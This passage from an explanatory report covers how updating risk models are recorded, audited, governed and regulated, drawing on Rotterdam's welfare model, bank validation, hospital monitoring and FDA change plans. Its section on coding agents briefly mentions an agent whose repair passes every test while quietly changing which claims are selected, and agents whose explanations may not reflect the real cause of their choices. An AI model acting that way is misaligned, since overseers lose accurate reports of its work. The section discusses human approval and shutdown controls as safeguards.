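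After the withdrawal, the caseworkers went back to making the selections. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that this was also a choice, since the city's own analysis had found the caseworkers' selections biased.

Lighthouse Reports later asked the city to rerun parts of its analysis on data that the city could not share under privacy law. The city could not reproduce its division of the cases into training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding, although they led to the same conclusions. Without the original division, nobody can tell which cases the model was trained on, and a new test that includes some of them will probably make the model look more accurate than it is. The city could have prevented this by saving a list of the case numbers in each part.

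The model's readability did help in some ways. Staff who reviewed a flagged application received its three most important data points and had to judge whether these clearly indicated a problem. Because the model was an EBM, the city could calculate exactly how much each data point contributed. Journalists could also enter an imaginary applicant and see how the model would treat her. An advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates objected to features such as year of birth, and the city removed them, but the council could have raised the same objections to an opaque model because it needed only a list of the features.

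The curves could not show that the training data contained far too many cases worth investigating, or that the labels depended on subjective judgments. They also could not show how many applicants of each nationality would be wrongly flagged, since that depends on which applicants have which features and how their investigations turn out. The city had to compare flags with outcomes for each group to find the bias, just as it would have with an opaque model. The curves would have been more useful for checking the reweighting. A maintainer could have compared them before and after it to see which features had acted as substitutes for nationality and how far the update had reduced their effect.

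## Records that let a past decision be rebuilt

A maintainer can compare two versions of a model, or explain last year's score, only if someone kept the right records. To test the records, an auditor can pick a person and a date and ask the maintainer to reproduce the score, the selection and the reasons. *Beyond Explainability*, by Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, includes a similar test in its checklist for managing machine learning. According to the checklist, a team should know whether it can replicate both the current model and the version first deployed, and how to access or recreate the training data.

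The maintainer can replicate a model by loading a saved copy or by training it again from the original data. Loading a copy is much easier and is enough to answer most claimants. Retraining matters when somebody wants to know why the model had the weights it did.

### Rebuilding one decision

Suppose the new claimant with several address changes asks in June why an official checked her claim on 3 February. Version 2 of the model has since replaced version 1. The maintainer looks up her claim in the log and finds the score (0.27), the threshold (0.20) and the model version. He loads version 1 and retrieves the facts the agency had about her on 3 February. He then runs that month's feature code, the software that turns a list of addresses into "several address changes: yes". Version 1 produces 0.27 again, and address changes contributed the most to the score. Because the scores match, he can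 be fairly confident that he has used the right model, data and code.

| Missing record | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Version 1's weights | Version 2 gives her 0.17, so the check looks like a mistake |
| Her features on 3 February | Her income has changed since then, so her current record gives 0.38 |
| The feature code | If newer code ignores moves within a city, she may no longer count as having several address changes and would score 0.10 |
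| The threshold | The maintainer gets 0.27 but can't tell whether it led to a check |
| The scores of the whole run | If the agency checks the 500 highest scores, he can't tell whether 0.27 was high enough |
| The training data, and the source and date of each label | He sees that address changes add 1.2 but can't find out why, or whether wrong labels are to blame |
| Random seeds and software versions | The saved model may not load, and retraining may produce a different one |

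Each fact needs two dates, one for when it became true and one for when the agency recorded it. If the claimant moved on 20 January and the agency recorded the move on 10 February, the score of 3 February was calculated without it. Labels need both dates too. If an official overturns a decision in May, the agency should add the new label without erasing the old one, because version 1 was trained on the old one.

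The log should also record how each claim was selected. An agency that checks some claims at random, as Britain's DWP does, will check some with a score of 0.05. Unless the log notes that the selection was random, such a check looks like a fault in the model.

### What was missing in Rotterdam

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes a reconstruction by outside journalists. Rotterdam chose welfare recipients to investigate using a model with 315 variables and 500 small decision trees, which it retrained every year. The city gave the journalists the source code and the model file for the version it used in 2020 and 2021. It withheld the training data for privacy reasons, but accidentally included real rows from it, without labels, in a file of charts.

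The journalists could therefore score any imaginary person, but they could not tell exactly who would have been selected, because the city selected by rank and they did not have every recipient's score. They estimated the threshold from the training data, where scores tended to be higher than among recipients in general. When they gave everyone in that data the characteristics of a migrant mother, more than 26% scored above the threshold. With an estimate of the threshold used in practice, the share was nearly 50%, so the missing scores left the result uncertain by almost a factor of two. The number of people selected is also unclear, since the account gives both the top 10%, which would be 3,000 of the city's 30,000 recipients, and an average of about 1,000 people.

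Without labels, Braun and colleagues also couldn't compare error rates between groups. Many recipients had the code "0" for spoken language, which made a high score more likely, and the city admitted that it did not know what the code meant. An agency therefore has to keep a record of what every value means with the data.

### Identifying a version

Maintainers can identify a version by its hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single weight produces a different hash. A version control system stores each file under its hash and records which earlier version it came from. Programmers have long used such systems for code. *MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) extends the practice to models, so that a maintainer can trace whether a fault came from an earlier model. The same system can store the hash of the training data, so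 that maintainers can later check whether a file is the one the model learned from.

A name such as "fraud model" is not enough to identify the version that made a past decision. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes a system for training large language models, points out that a model's public name identifies where to send requests, but the weights behind it can change. That system automatically records each training stage's settings, file locations and links to earlier stages as soon as the stage finishes, before anyone can alter or forget them.

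*Model persistence*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn, recommends keeping an unchangeable copy of the training data, the source code, the software versions and the model's cross-validation score. A developer who rebuilds the model can use that score to check that it performs about as well as before. The library does not support loading a model saved under a different version, and doing so can cause a crash or different results. An agency with a scorecard can avoid this danger by also saving the weights as plain text, since anyone can add up a score from them without the library.

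Models in public collections rarely have formal versions. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) examined about 380,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Just over 550, about one in 700, had tags marking releases.

### Why retraining may give a different model

Many training programs use random numbers, for example to choose a neural network's starting weights or the order of the cases. A number called the seed determines the whole sequence, so a maintainer who saves the seed can repeat the sequence.

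Rounding can still cause differences. A computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets 0.6000000000000001 if it starts with the first two numbers and 0.6 if it starts with the last two. Graphics processors do many additions at once and may combine them in a different order each time. A tiny difference can decide which of two almost equally good tests a decision tree uses, and everything below that test changes as a result. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) gives an example of models that differed because of hardware even though the procedure and the software seed were the same. LightGBM has a setting for repeatable training, but it is off by default. Even with it on, LightGBM's developers expect different results from another version of the program or another computer system.

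Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much the seed alone can change a person's score. They trained each model 100 times on the same 500 simulated cases and looked at people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%. The table gives the average width of the range containing the middle 95% of each person's scores.

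| Model | Range from seeds alone |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 0 points |
| Logistic regression, random small steps | 8.3 points |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 10.7 points |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 13.7 points |

Each model's overall accuracy barely changed from one training run to the next. A readable form did not guarantee repeatability either, since the repeatability of logistic regression depended on the training method. Miller and Blume say that changing the seed affected the networks about as much as drawing new training data. With 500 cases, however, new data moved the larger network's scores across 49 points, more than three times as far as changing the seed did.

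They also define a decision flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that disagree about whether a person is above the threshold. If 30 of 100 retrained models select a claimant, 30 × 70 = 2,100 of the 4,950 possible pairs disagree, a flip rate of 42%. An agency that explained her selection only by her address and income would be omitting the effect of the random seed used in training.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that nobody can reconstruct a model's training afterwards, so only a record made at the time is authoritative. This is too strong for a scorecard with deterministic training, and it may be too strong for neural networks. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording the sources of randomness and replaying them. But exact repetition generally requires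 the same kind of processor and the same software release, so an agency might have to keep old machines running for years, which costs more than saving the finished model.

Developers can also make predictions depend less on the random seed. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data, can make predictions stable across seeds. If the random differences between models are independent, averaging 25 models reduces the spread to a fifth of a single model's. An EBM already averages its curves over several subsamples and stays readable.

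### Logs that reveal tampering

Suppose a manager responds to a complaint by changing the threshold in an old log entry. An append-only log lets programs add entries but not alter them, and chained hashes reveal whether someone has got around this rule:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the hash function. If the manager changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches its contents. If he recalculates that hash, entry 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. An auditor can also filter such a log by model and date to see, for example, who approved each release.

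Someone with full control of the log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling which tools AI agents may use, therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to a place where nobody can overwrite it. A benefit agency could send this 64-character hash to an outside auditor every evening. Nakrani (2026) measured tens of microseconds per entry in *AuditWeave*. At 50 microseconds each, recording 500,000 scores would take 25 seconds. The program also detected every change in 2,000 trials, as expected from the mathematics.

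An intact chain shows only that nobody edited the log afterwards. If the software recorded the wrong threshold, the chain preserves the error. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) therefore treats the chain and a replay of the events as separate tests. It also warns against including incidental details in a hash meant for comparing updates, because two otherwise identical updates would then have different hashes.

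### Every state, or checkpoints and a stream

Storage is hardly a problem for a model with monthly updates. Suppose an agency scores 500,000 claims a month on 50 features and uses 8 bytes for each number. Each month, the features take 200 MB, the scores 4 MB, a training set of 20,000 claims 8 MB, and an EBM with 2,300 numbers 18 KB. A year of complete records comes to about 2.5 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

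Suppose a card company has a neural network with 10 million weights, at 4 bytes each, that learns from a million labelled payments a year, one at a time. The company can save the network after every update, or it can save a full copy, called a checkpoint, every 10,000 updates and keep the payments the network learned from in between.

| | Every state | Checkpoints and stream |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the network | 40,000 GB | 4 GB |
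| Payments needed to rebuild a state | None | 0.4 GB |
| Work needed to rebuild a state | Load one copy | Load one copy and replay up to 9,999 updates |

Checkpoints save a lot of space, but a replay works only if it uses the same payments in the same order and the software gives the same results each time. *Auditability Is Not One Property* describes a log that records the model's hash before and after every update. A maintainer can use this log to check whether a replay reached the right state and, if not, to find the update where it went wrong.

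A scorecard with 18 weights takes up 144 bytes, so a million versions of it fit into 144 MB. Maintainers can save every version and restore any of them without keeping the cases the scorecard learned from.

Storing only the differences between versions saves space, but the computer must reassemble a version before anyone can use it. *ModelHub* (2016) uses this method. Hao and colleagues cut storage by a factor of up to seven, and note that high storage costs otherwise lead people to delete intermediate models they may need later. In *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026), the records for twelve versions added about 10% to storage, less than an eighth of what separate copies of those records would have taken. The saving depends on how much each update leaves unchanged, so it will be smaller for a network in which every case changes most of the weights.

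### Model cards and update cards

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it works for different groups and where it is unreliable. Hatherley suggests adding update cards, which would tell users how the model's performance, training population, limitations and biases have changed. An update card for version 2 of the invented model could state that several address changes now add 0.6 instead of 1.2 and that the decision changed for three of the eight kinds of claim. It could also explain why the agency made the update.

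Many developers don't write even a first model card. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) found that about 754,000 of the 2.3 million models on Hugging Face in December 2025 had none (*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*). The cards that exist tend to be short, with a median of 238 words according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

It is harder to establish how often developers revise model cards. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* counted 224,789 changes to the files that serve as cards and 137,669 to the most common weights file, often made at the same time. These counts probably include the creation of each file, because a standard settings file had 381,570 changes, almost exactly one per model. If so, the cards averaged less than one change per model, even counting their creation. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models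 on Hugging Face* (2023) found that some models with frequent changes seemed well maintained only because a program saved them after every training step.

Many of these models are experiments that nobody intends to maintain, so banks and agencies may do better. But public bodies also leave gaps. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Rotterdam's model, *reexamining benefit recipients*, still listed no impact assessment when it was last edited in July 2024, more than two years after the city stopped using the model.

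Hatherley objects that update cards become unworkable if a model changes every other day, and that they would give busy users more to read without explaining why one patient's result had changed. Automation solves much of the first problem. A program can fill in the hashes, the performance for each group and the number of changed decisions. Tools such as yProv4ML, which *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes, already collect settings and results during training. But a program can't supply the reason for an update unless somebody enters it.

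An agency that updates its model daily could generate a card for each update and have a maintainer write a summary every month, or sooner if more than 1% of decisions change. The summary should compare the model with last month's version, because thirty small changes can add up to a large one. For an opaque model, even a perfect card describes the model in general and not a particular patient's result.

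### Keeping data and deleting it

Complete records conflict with privacy. European data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, with exceptions such as legal claims. The invented agency's archive would hold the income and address history of hundreds of thousands of people whom no official ever checked, and Rotterdam's accidental disclosure shows how such data can be released by mistake. But a claimant may not learn until years later that she needs the record, as happened to many Dutch parents.

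The agency can set different retention periods for different records. It could keep each claimant's features and score for as long as she can challenge the decision, delete the training data sooner, and keep every version of the model. After deleting the training data, it could still rebuild her score but could not retrain the model to investigate its weights.

The agency can also delete the contents of a log entry without breaking the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chained hashes cover a fingerprint of the personal details, not the encrypted details themselves, so operators can erase the details later. An auditor can still verify that a decision took place and what its outcome was, but cannot recalculate the score. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log that stores hashes in place of sensitive details from the start. If the claimant has kept her own copy of the details, the agency can check it against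 the hash. Anyone can work out a yes-or-no answer from a plain hash by hashing both answers and comparing, so the agency has to add a long random number before hashing and store that number separately.

For a very small model, totals can replace the individual records. In the invented model, each of the eight kinds of claim can be correct or incorrect, which makes 16 groups. The training penalty depends only on how many claims fall into each group, so the agency could delete every training record, keep 16 numbers and get the same weights, apart from rounding. This stops working as features are added, because seventeen yes-or-no features allow 131,072 kinds of claim, and many groups would contain a single person, whom the totals could identify.

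Synthetic data, artificial cases that imitate the real ones, avoids keeping anyone's actual record but can change an audit's result. Braun and colleagues repeated their Rotterdam tests on synthetic cases and mostly got similar results, except on gender. The model flagged women more often than men in the real training data, but men slightly more often in the synthetic data.

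## Who maintains the model and who can stop it

Records are useful only if somebody has the job of using them. When a model keeps updating, somebody has to watch for drift, approve updates, explain what changed, answer complaints and switch the model off if it does harm. A single developer at the invented agency could do all of this, but she would be approving her own updates and judging complaints about her own mistakes, and nobody could take over if she left.

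Burt and colleagues divide the work among five roles. Data owners look after the data, data scientists build and maintain the model, and domain experts understand the problem it should solve. Validators check the technical work, and governance staff check the legal risks. Drift alarms go to both the data owner and the data scientists. The team saves every alarm so reviewers can later see how it responded.

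Dealing with alarms can take up much of a team's time. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, who reported that monitoring strained their resources, that alarm thresholds were hard to set, and that too many alarms caused people to stop paying attention, a problem known as alert fatigue. A bank with 25 models and 20 features in each has 500 features to watch. If it tests each feature once a month and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, it will get about 25 false alarms a month even if nothing has changed.

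Organisations divide these jobs in different ways. The table compares three common arrangements.

| | Bank with its own model | Hospital with its own model | Customer of a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the internals | The developer and the validator | The hospital's data scientists | Often only the vendor |
| Who can refuse an update | The validator, if he has enough standing, or the model's owner | Often a committee, if the hospital has given it that power | The customer, if the contract and the software allow it |
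| What happens when the builders leave | The validator and the documents remain | Much of the knowledge may leave with them | The customer depends on the vendor to replace them |

### A bank's developer, validator and owner

American bank regulators want someone other than the developer to question a model. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in April 2026, calls this "effective challenge". The challenger needs the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Without that standing, the head of lending could ignore even an excellent report.

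Before the bank first uses a model, the validator normally reviews its design, the choice of data and the developer's own tests, and compares the model's predictions with real outcomes. The model's owner, usually the head of the business that relies on its scores, decides how to use it. Internal auditors check that the validation was rigorous and that people followed the bank's policies, but they don't repeat the validation.

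This division suits a model that changes every few years better than one that changes every month, as some of the Kenyan bank's models do. If a full validation took one person three weeks, a bank that updated 25 models a month would need about 17 full-time validators. Instead, the validator could approve the updating procedure and set limits, for example that the features stay the same and no more than 2% of decisions change. Updates within the limits would go live after an automatic test, and the validator would examine the others. The Federal Reserve leaves room for this by accepting that the frequency of validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes. The validator would still have to compare the current version with the last one he examined, because small updates can add up to a large change.

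The guidance also allows for emergencies in which a bank has to use a model before anyone has validated it. The bank should then limit how it uses the model or monitor it more closely. This exception is riskier for a self-learning model, because the unvalidated version's decisions may determine which cases the next version learns from.

Regulators now put less weight on where the validator sits in the organisation. Burt and colleagues read the previous guidance, from 2011, as requiring challenge to be separate from development. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on that guidance, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Under the new guidance, validation should still have "sufficient independence", but its quality depends on its rigour and not on organisational structure. This is partly right, since a separate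 department can approve everything it receives. However, even a careful developer who chose the label herself is unlikely to notice that it measures the wrong thing. Burt and colleagues suggest that validators should also work as developers on other projects. Even a team of two could do this by checking each other's models.

Banks are free to do less than the guidance describes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, confirms in its *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes sound practice but contains no figures on how many banks achieve it.

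### Hospital teams

Better published figures are available for hospitals, though their arrangements are looser. IHI, an American institute that works to improve healthcare, describes organisations that assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist. It adds that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for thorough monitoring. A data science team at the Mayo Clinic took six months to build a monitoring platform and then had to maintain it.

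Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed answers from 1,587 American hospitals that used predictive models in 2024. Of these hospitals, 79% evaluated or monitored models after deployment, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. About 3% reported no monitoring. The other 18% answered that they did not know, although the survey was addressed to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

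Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) give a bleaker account in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. They interviewed 21 experts and found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals that build their own models. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the survey asked whether hospitals monitored their models, not how well. A senior official at one academic medical centre recalled that it had monitored nothing about five years earlier and then began with yearly checks. A hospital with only yearly checks could truthfully have told the survey that it monitored its models. The interviewees came partly from personal contacts, so the study can't show how common poor maintenance is.

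It is also unclear who is responsible. In the survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive models, and a quarter named four. Two-thirds had a special committee or task force, while 41% named IT staff. Chang and colleagues compare this with the layers of review in banks. Owens and colleagues instead describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which many professions take part but nobody takes on maintenance. One computer scientist told them that monitoring was not a researcher's job and that hospital IT departments were already overwhelmed. The number of accountable bodies doesn't show which description is right, because a bank's developer and validator have different tasks, whereas four hospital committees may each assume that another is watching the model.

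Faults can last a long time in these conditions. Another interviewee had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Any risk model that used those results would have received wrong inputs.

Drawing mainly on earlier sociological research, Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals may even benefit from not looking for harms, since they are not always liable for those they did not know about. Their own interviews provide more direct evidence for another motive, the fear of being "left behind" by competitors.

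One interviewee proposed copying the rules for American hospital laboratories. Each laboratory must appoint a director, who can delegate the work but remains the single point of contact. Inspectors visit the laboratories, which must also check a test locally even if another hospital has validated it. A similar director for risk models would make it clear whom to call, although the hospital would still have to pay for the monitoring.

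### When the vendor has the model and the customer has the outcomes

Many hospitals do not build the models they use. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that, among hospitals with predictive models in 2025, 74% had models from their electronic records supplier, 68% used models from other companies, and 55% reported developing some themselves.

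A vendor knows what changed in the latest version of a model and the hospital knows what happened to its patients, but each may lack the other's information. A policy expert told Owens and colleagues that developers watch a model at a large academic hospital but have no idea how it performs at a community clinic in southern Idaho. The expert expected it to fail there without the developers noticing.

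The sepsis model sold by Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic records, shows why outcomes and their timing matter. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in 53% when the predictions were made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors who order that test already suspect an infection, so much of the model's apparent success came too late to help them. A hospital can discover this because it records the time of every order. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

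A small customer may have too few cases to notice a bad update. Suppose an update raises the share of sepsis cases detected from 70% to 72% across all of a vendor's customers, but lowers it from 70% to 55% at a rural hospital with 40 cases a year. The hospital would detect 22 cases instead of 28. It would take a year to see this drop, and one that large would happen by chance in roughly one year in ten even if the model hadn't changed. If the vendor let the hospital run both versions on last year's records, it could see the difference before the update went live.

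A customer can ask for such access in the contract. The following terms would each deal with a different part of the problem.

| Contract term | What it lets the customer do |
|---|---|
| Advance notice with a description of the change | Prepare staff and look for likely side effects |
| A version number with every score | Match outcomes to the version that made the prediction |
| A period with access to both versions | Test the update on its own cases |
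| A right to postpone the update or return to the old version | Refuse a harmful change without giving up the model |
| A copy of the model held by a third party | Keep using the model if the vendor closes |

The right to postpone updates needs limits. A vendor with 300 customers can't maintain a different version for each, and an update may repair a serious fault. A contract might therefore let customers wait 60 days, except for urgent repairs. Neither of the two hospital surveys reports how often contracts include such terms.

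Banks face the same gap when they use a vendor's model. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that the vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still advises the bank to learn how the vendor designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performs. The bank should also compare the scores with its own outcomes. If it can't change the model, it can make its own adjustment to the scores, called an overlay, such as a recalibration. An overlay is reliable only until the next update, because the update may fix the same fault and the overlay would then correct it a second time.

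Customers may also want something in return for sharing their outcomes. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, most participants thought the vendor and the hospital should share responsibility for monitoring. One objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". Two participants thought compensation would be fair, perhaps as a discount or paid research time, because the feedback takes radiologists' time and helps a private company.

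### When the builders leave

An informatics specialist told Owens and colleagues that keeping staff was the hardest part of the work. The specialist's university could afford only junior engineers, who learned the system and then left for better-paid jobs. If one person understands a model and has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year, she has a 51% chance of still being there after three years and a 26% chance after six, which is roughly how long France's Caf used its previous model.

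The same problem arises when a vendor stops supporting a model. RiskSpan, a consultancy, cites the 2011 American guidance that banks should keep enough knowledge in-house to cope without the vendor. RiskSpan also warns against leaving all contact with the vendor to one person. The 2026 guidance recommends documentation to help a bank keep operating, but its section on vendors no longer includes the advice about losing a vendor.

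An agency can test a handover before the model's maintainer leaves. Working in a test system with only the written instructions, her successor could update the model, rebuild an old score and switch the model off. Whenever he has to ask her a question, he has found a gap in the instructions.

### The power to switch it off

Burt and colleagues want everyone involved in building, validating or auditing a model to know how to remove it, what would replace it and what the removal would affect. Their checklist also includes a question about whether the auditors have enough authority to withdraw a model that is too risky. In Amsterdam, the responsible alderman had that authority and used it to end Smart Check. A customer may have it too, as the University of Michigan Hospital did when it switched off its commercial sepsis model.

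The power to switch off a model is of little use without a fallback such as random checks, because managers would be reluctant to use it if that stopped all checking. With a fallback, the invented agency could let the developer, the validator or a senior caseworker suspend the model, but require both the validator and the owner to approve its return. An unnecessary suspension would make the agency's checks less effective for a few days. In a hospital it could lead to a death, so there it may be better to return to the previous version than to have no alarm at all.

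A warning is a milder option than stopping the model. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model that the US veterans' health service uses nationwide. The paper still recommends regular audits, agreed limits on drift and immediate alerts to users when performance is likely to suffer. A doctor who receives such an alert can rely less on the score while the maintainers investigate.

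### What caseworkers can tell the developers

The people who handle the cases may see a fault before it appears in any statistic, but each sees only a small part of it. One of Owens and colleagues' interviewees imagined a tool that worked badly for middle-aged Muslim women. With such a tool, one nurse might notice a mistake and another a similar one months later, and each would take it for an isolated case because nobody collects their observations.

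Suppose the invented agency has 40 caseworkers who check 400 claims a month, and about 30% of these claims are incorrect. The model often selects foster families because the children's moves look like address changes. In a year it selects 20 such families, and only one of their claims is incorrect. The average caseworker meets one of these families every two years and has no reason to suspect a pattern. The pattern is visible when the 20 cases are viewed together, because about six of the claims would be incorrect at the usual rate, and the chance of finding one or fewer is less than 1%.

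The developer can't find this pattern in the model's data if no feature records foster care. Caseworkers therefore need a place to record why a selection seemed mistaken, since the label "correct" doesn't include a reason. Someone also has to group and count these comments every month.

Hiding scores from caseworkers, as happened at Toeslagen, makes it harder for developers to get their opinion of the model. An agency could hide the score until the caseworker has recorded her decision, then show her which features contributed most and ask whether they made sense. Her decision would remain independent of the score, and the developer would still get her opinion of the model. The caseworker might remember the explanation when she sees a similar claim, so the agency should use this method for only some cases.

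Users can also contribute before deployment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins developed with continuing advice from nurses and intensive-care doctors. A trial at several hospitals found fewer deaths from sepsis with TREWS. But the two systems also differed in their training data, definition of sepsis and the support they received, so the comparison can't show how much the advice helped.

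### Maintenance by coding agents

A coding agent, an AI system that can write and run programs to complete a task, could investigate a drift alarm, repair the feature code, retrain the model and write the report. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes agents that can trigger retraining or return a model to a stable version, but it found that both still needed extensive manual oversight. That finding dates from October 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since.

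There is little public evidence about agents that maintain risk models, partly because researchers use the word "agent" for different things. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes a program that learns when retraining is worthwhile, even though labels arrive late. In tests it did better than a fixed schedule that retrained equally often. But it decides only when to retrain and doesn't write or repair code.

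*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) describes how a bank could test whether agents help its validators. The bank keeps a complete validation process that uses no language model, as both a fallback and a comparison, and authorises agents one task at a time. Suppose validators find 8 faults by hand, 11 with ordinary scripts and 12 with scripts and an agent. A bank that compared only the first and last figures would credit the agent with four extra faults, when it had added one. The paper reports no results from agents, so it does not show whether they add anything.

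Reviewing an agent's work differs from reviewing ordinary code because a small change can affect many people. Suppose the responsible developer asks an agent to repair a program that counts some address changes twice. The agent's new version passes every test but also stops counting moves within the same city. The change is a few lines long and looks reasonable, so she might approve it. She would see the effect in a list of the claims whose selection changed, provided that she or an independent program produces it.

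She also has to keep understanding the model. If she approves a hundred repairs she could not have made herself, the agency will be in much the same position as if the model's builder had left. One advantage of an agent over a departing colleague is that the agency can automatically save the agent's instructions, commands and test results. Those records show what the agent did, but its explanations may not give the real cause of its choices. If the same agent writes both the update and the validation report, a mistaken assumption in one is likely to appear in the other, so the bank loses the independence that validation should provide.

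American regulators treat the risk model and the agent separately. The April 2026 guidance covers an ordinary credit model but excludes generative and agentic AI, so banks choose their own controls for an agent that edits the model. In November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess such systems. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the framework "may" guide examiners but imposes no new duties on banks. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the considerations include human approval for consequential decisions, records that let a bank reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and procedures to suspend the agent or reverse its actions.

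Regulators had already begun asking banks similar questions. In October, Reuters reported that they wanted to know what limits banks set on agents, who approves the agents' actions and how banks can shut the agents down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Those questions centred on cybersecurity, but a bank could apply the same limits to model maintenance. It could let an agent prepare a candidate version in a test system but withhold the password needed to release it, so a person has to approve every update before it reaches customers.

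## What the law lets a model change after approval

An organisation can set its own tests for an update, but the law may also require permission for the update or forbid it. What the law allows depends mostly on what the model does.

A scorecard like the invented agency's has three features. Every month a program refits their weights to newly labelled cases without changing the features themselves. In September the developers add a fourth feature, the person's age. The rules for these two changes would differ between a hospital using such a model to detect sepsis, an agency selecting benefit claims, a bank assessing borrowers and a border authority screening air passengers.

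### Medical devices: approval in advance

A company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device in the United States, and it normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median wait of 162 days for the devices that FDA authorised in 2024. At that pace, a company that updated its sepsis model every month would have five more versions ready before FDA decided on the first.

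Since December 2022, federal law has let a company avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its device. If FDA authorises both, the company can make the planned changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of such a plan. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same three parts in its summary of the new edition. The last column of the table applies them to the sepsis scorecard, with invented limits.

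| Part of the plan | What it contains | For the monthly reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether people or software will make them | Staff refit three weights every month, using the same features |
| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | On new patients, the model must detect at least 80% of sepsis cases without raising more false alarms than the original |
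| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | The weights may come to suit the largest hospital, so the company tests each hospital separately |

FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as the previous version. This limits the slow decline that Feng and colleagues called bio-creep. If a version fails because of the planned change itself, the company should record the failure and not release the version.

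FDA is also willing to consider plans in which software releases updates without any human step. It acknowledges that these plans are more complex and suggests that companies set boundaries for them. For the scorecard, a boundary might keep every weight within 0.3 of its original value.

A plan could therefore cover the monthly reweighting. It could also cover the new feature, since FDA gives age as an example of an input a company might add. But the company has to name the feature in the plan. If its developers discover only in September that age is useful, they will probably need a new application.

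FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan can be. In one, a company's plan allows it to retrain a model that recommends ventilator settings, but the company needs a new authorisation when it has to change the reference standard, the method that determines the right answer for each patient. The sepsis company would probably need one too if hospitals adopted a new definition of sepsis. In another example, retraining enables an alarm that only detected a patient's decline to predict it before it begins. The company needs authorisation before it can offer prediction as a new use.

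The law generally treats a device that departs from its plan as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published principles that likewise limit such plans to changes within the device's original purpose (IMDRF, 2026).

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has an authorised plan. Version 1 used only chest scans. In version 2, the developer, IMVARIA, added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, as *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes. When this information is missing, the program uses version 1, as it did for 29 of the 300 test patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

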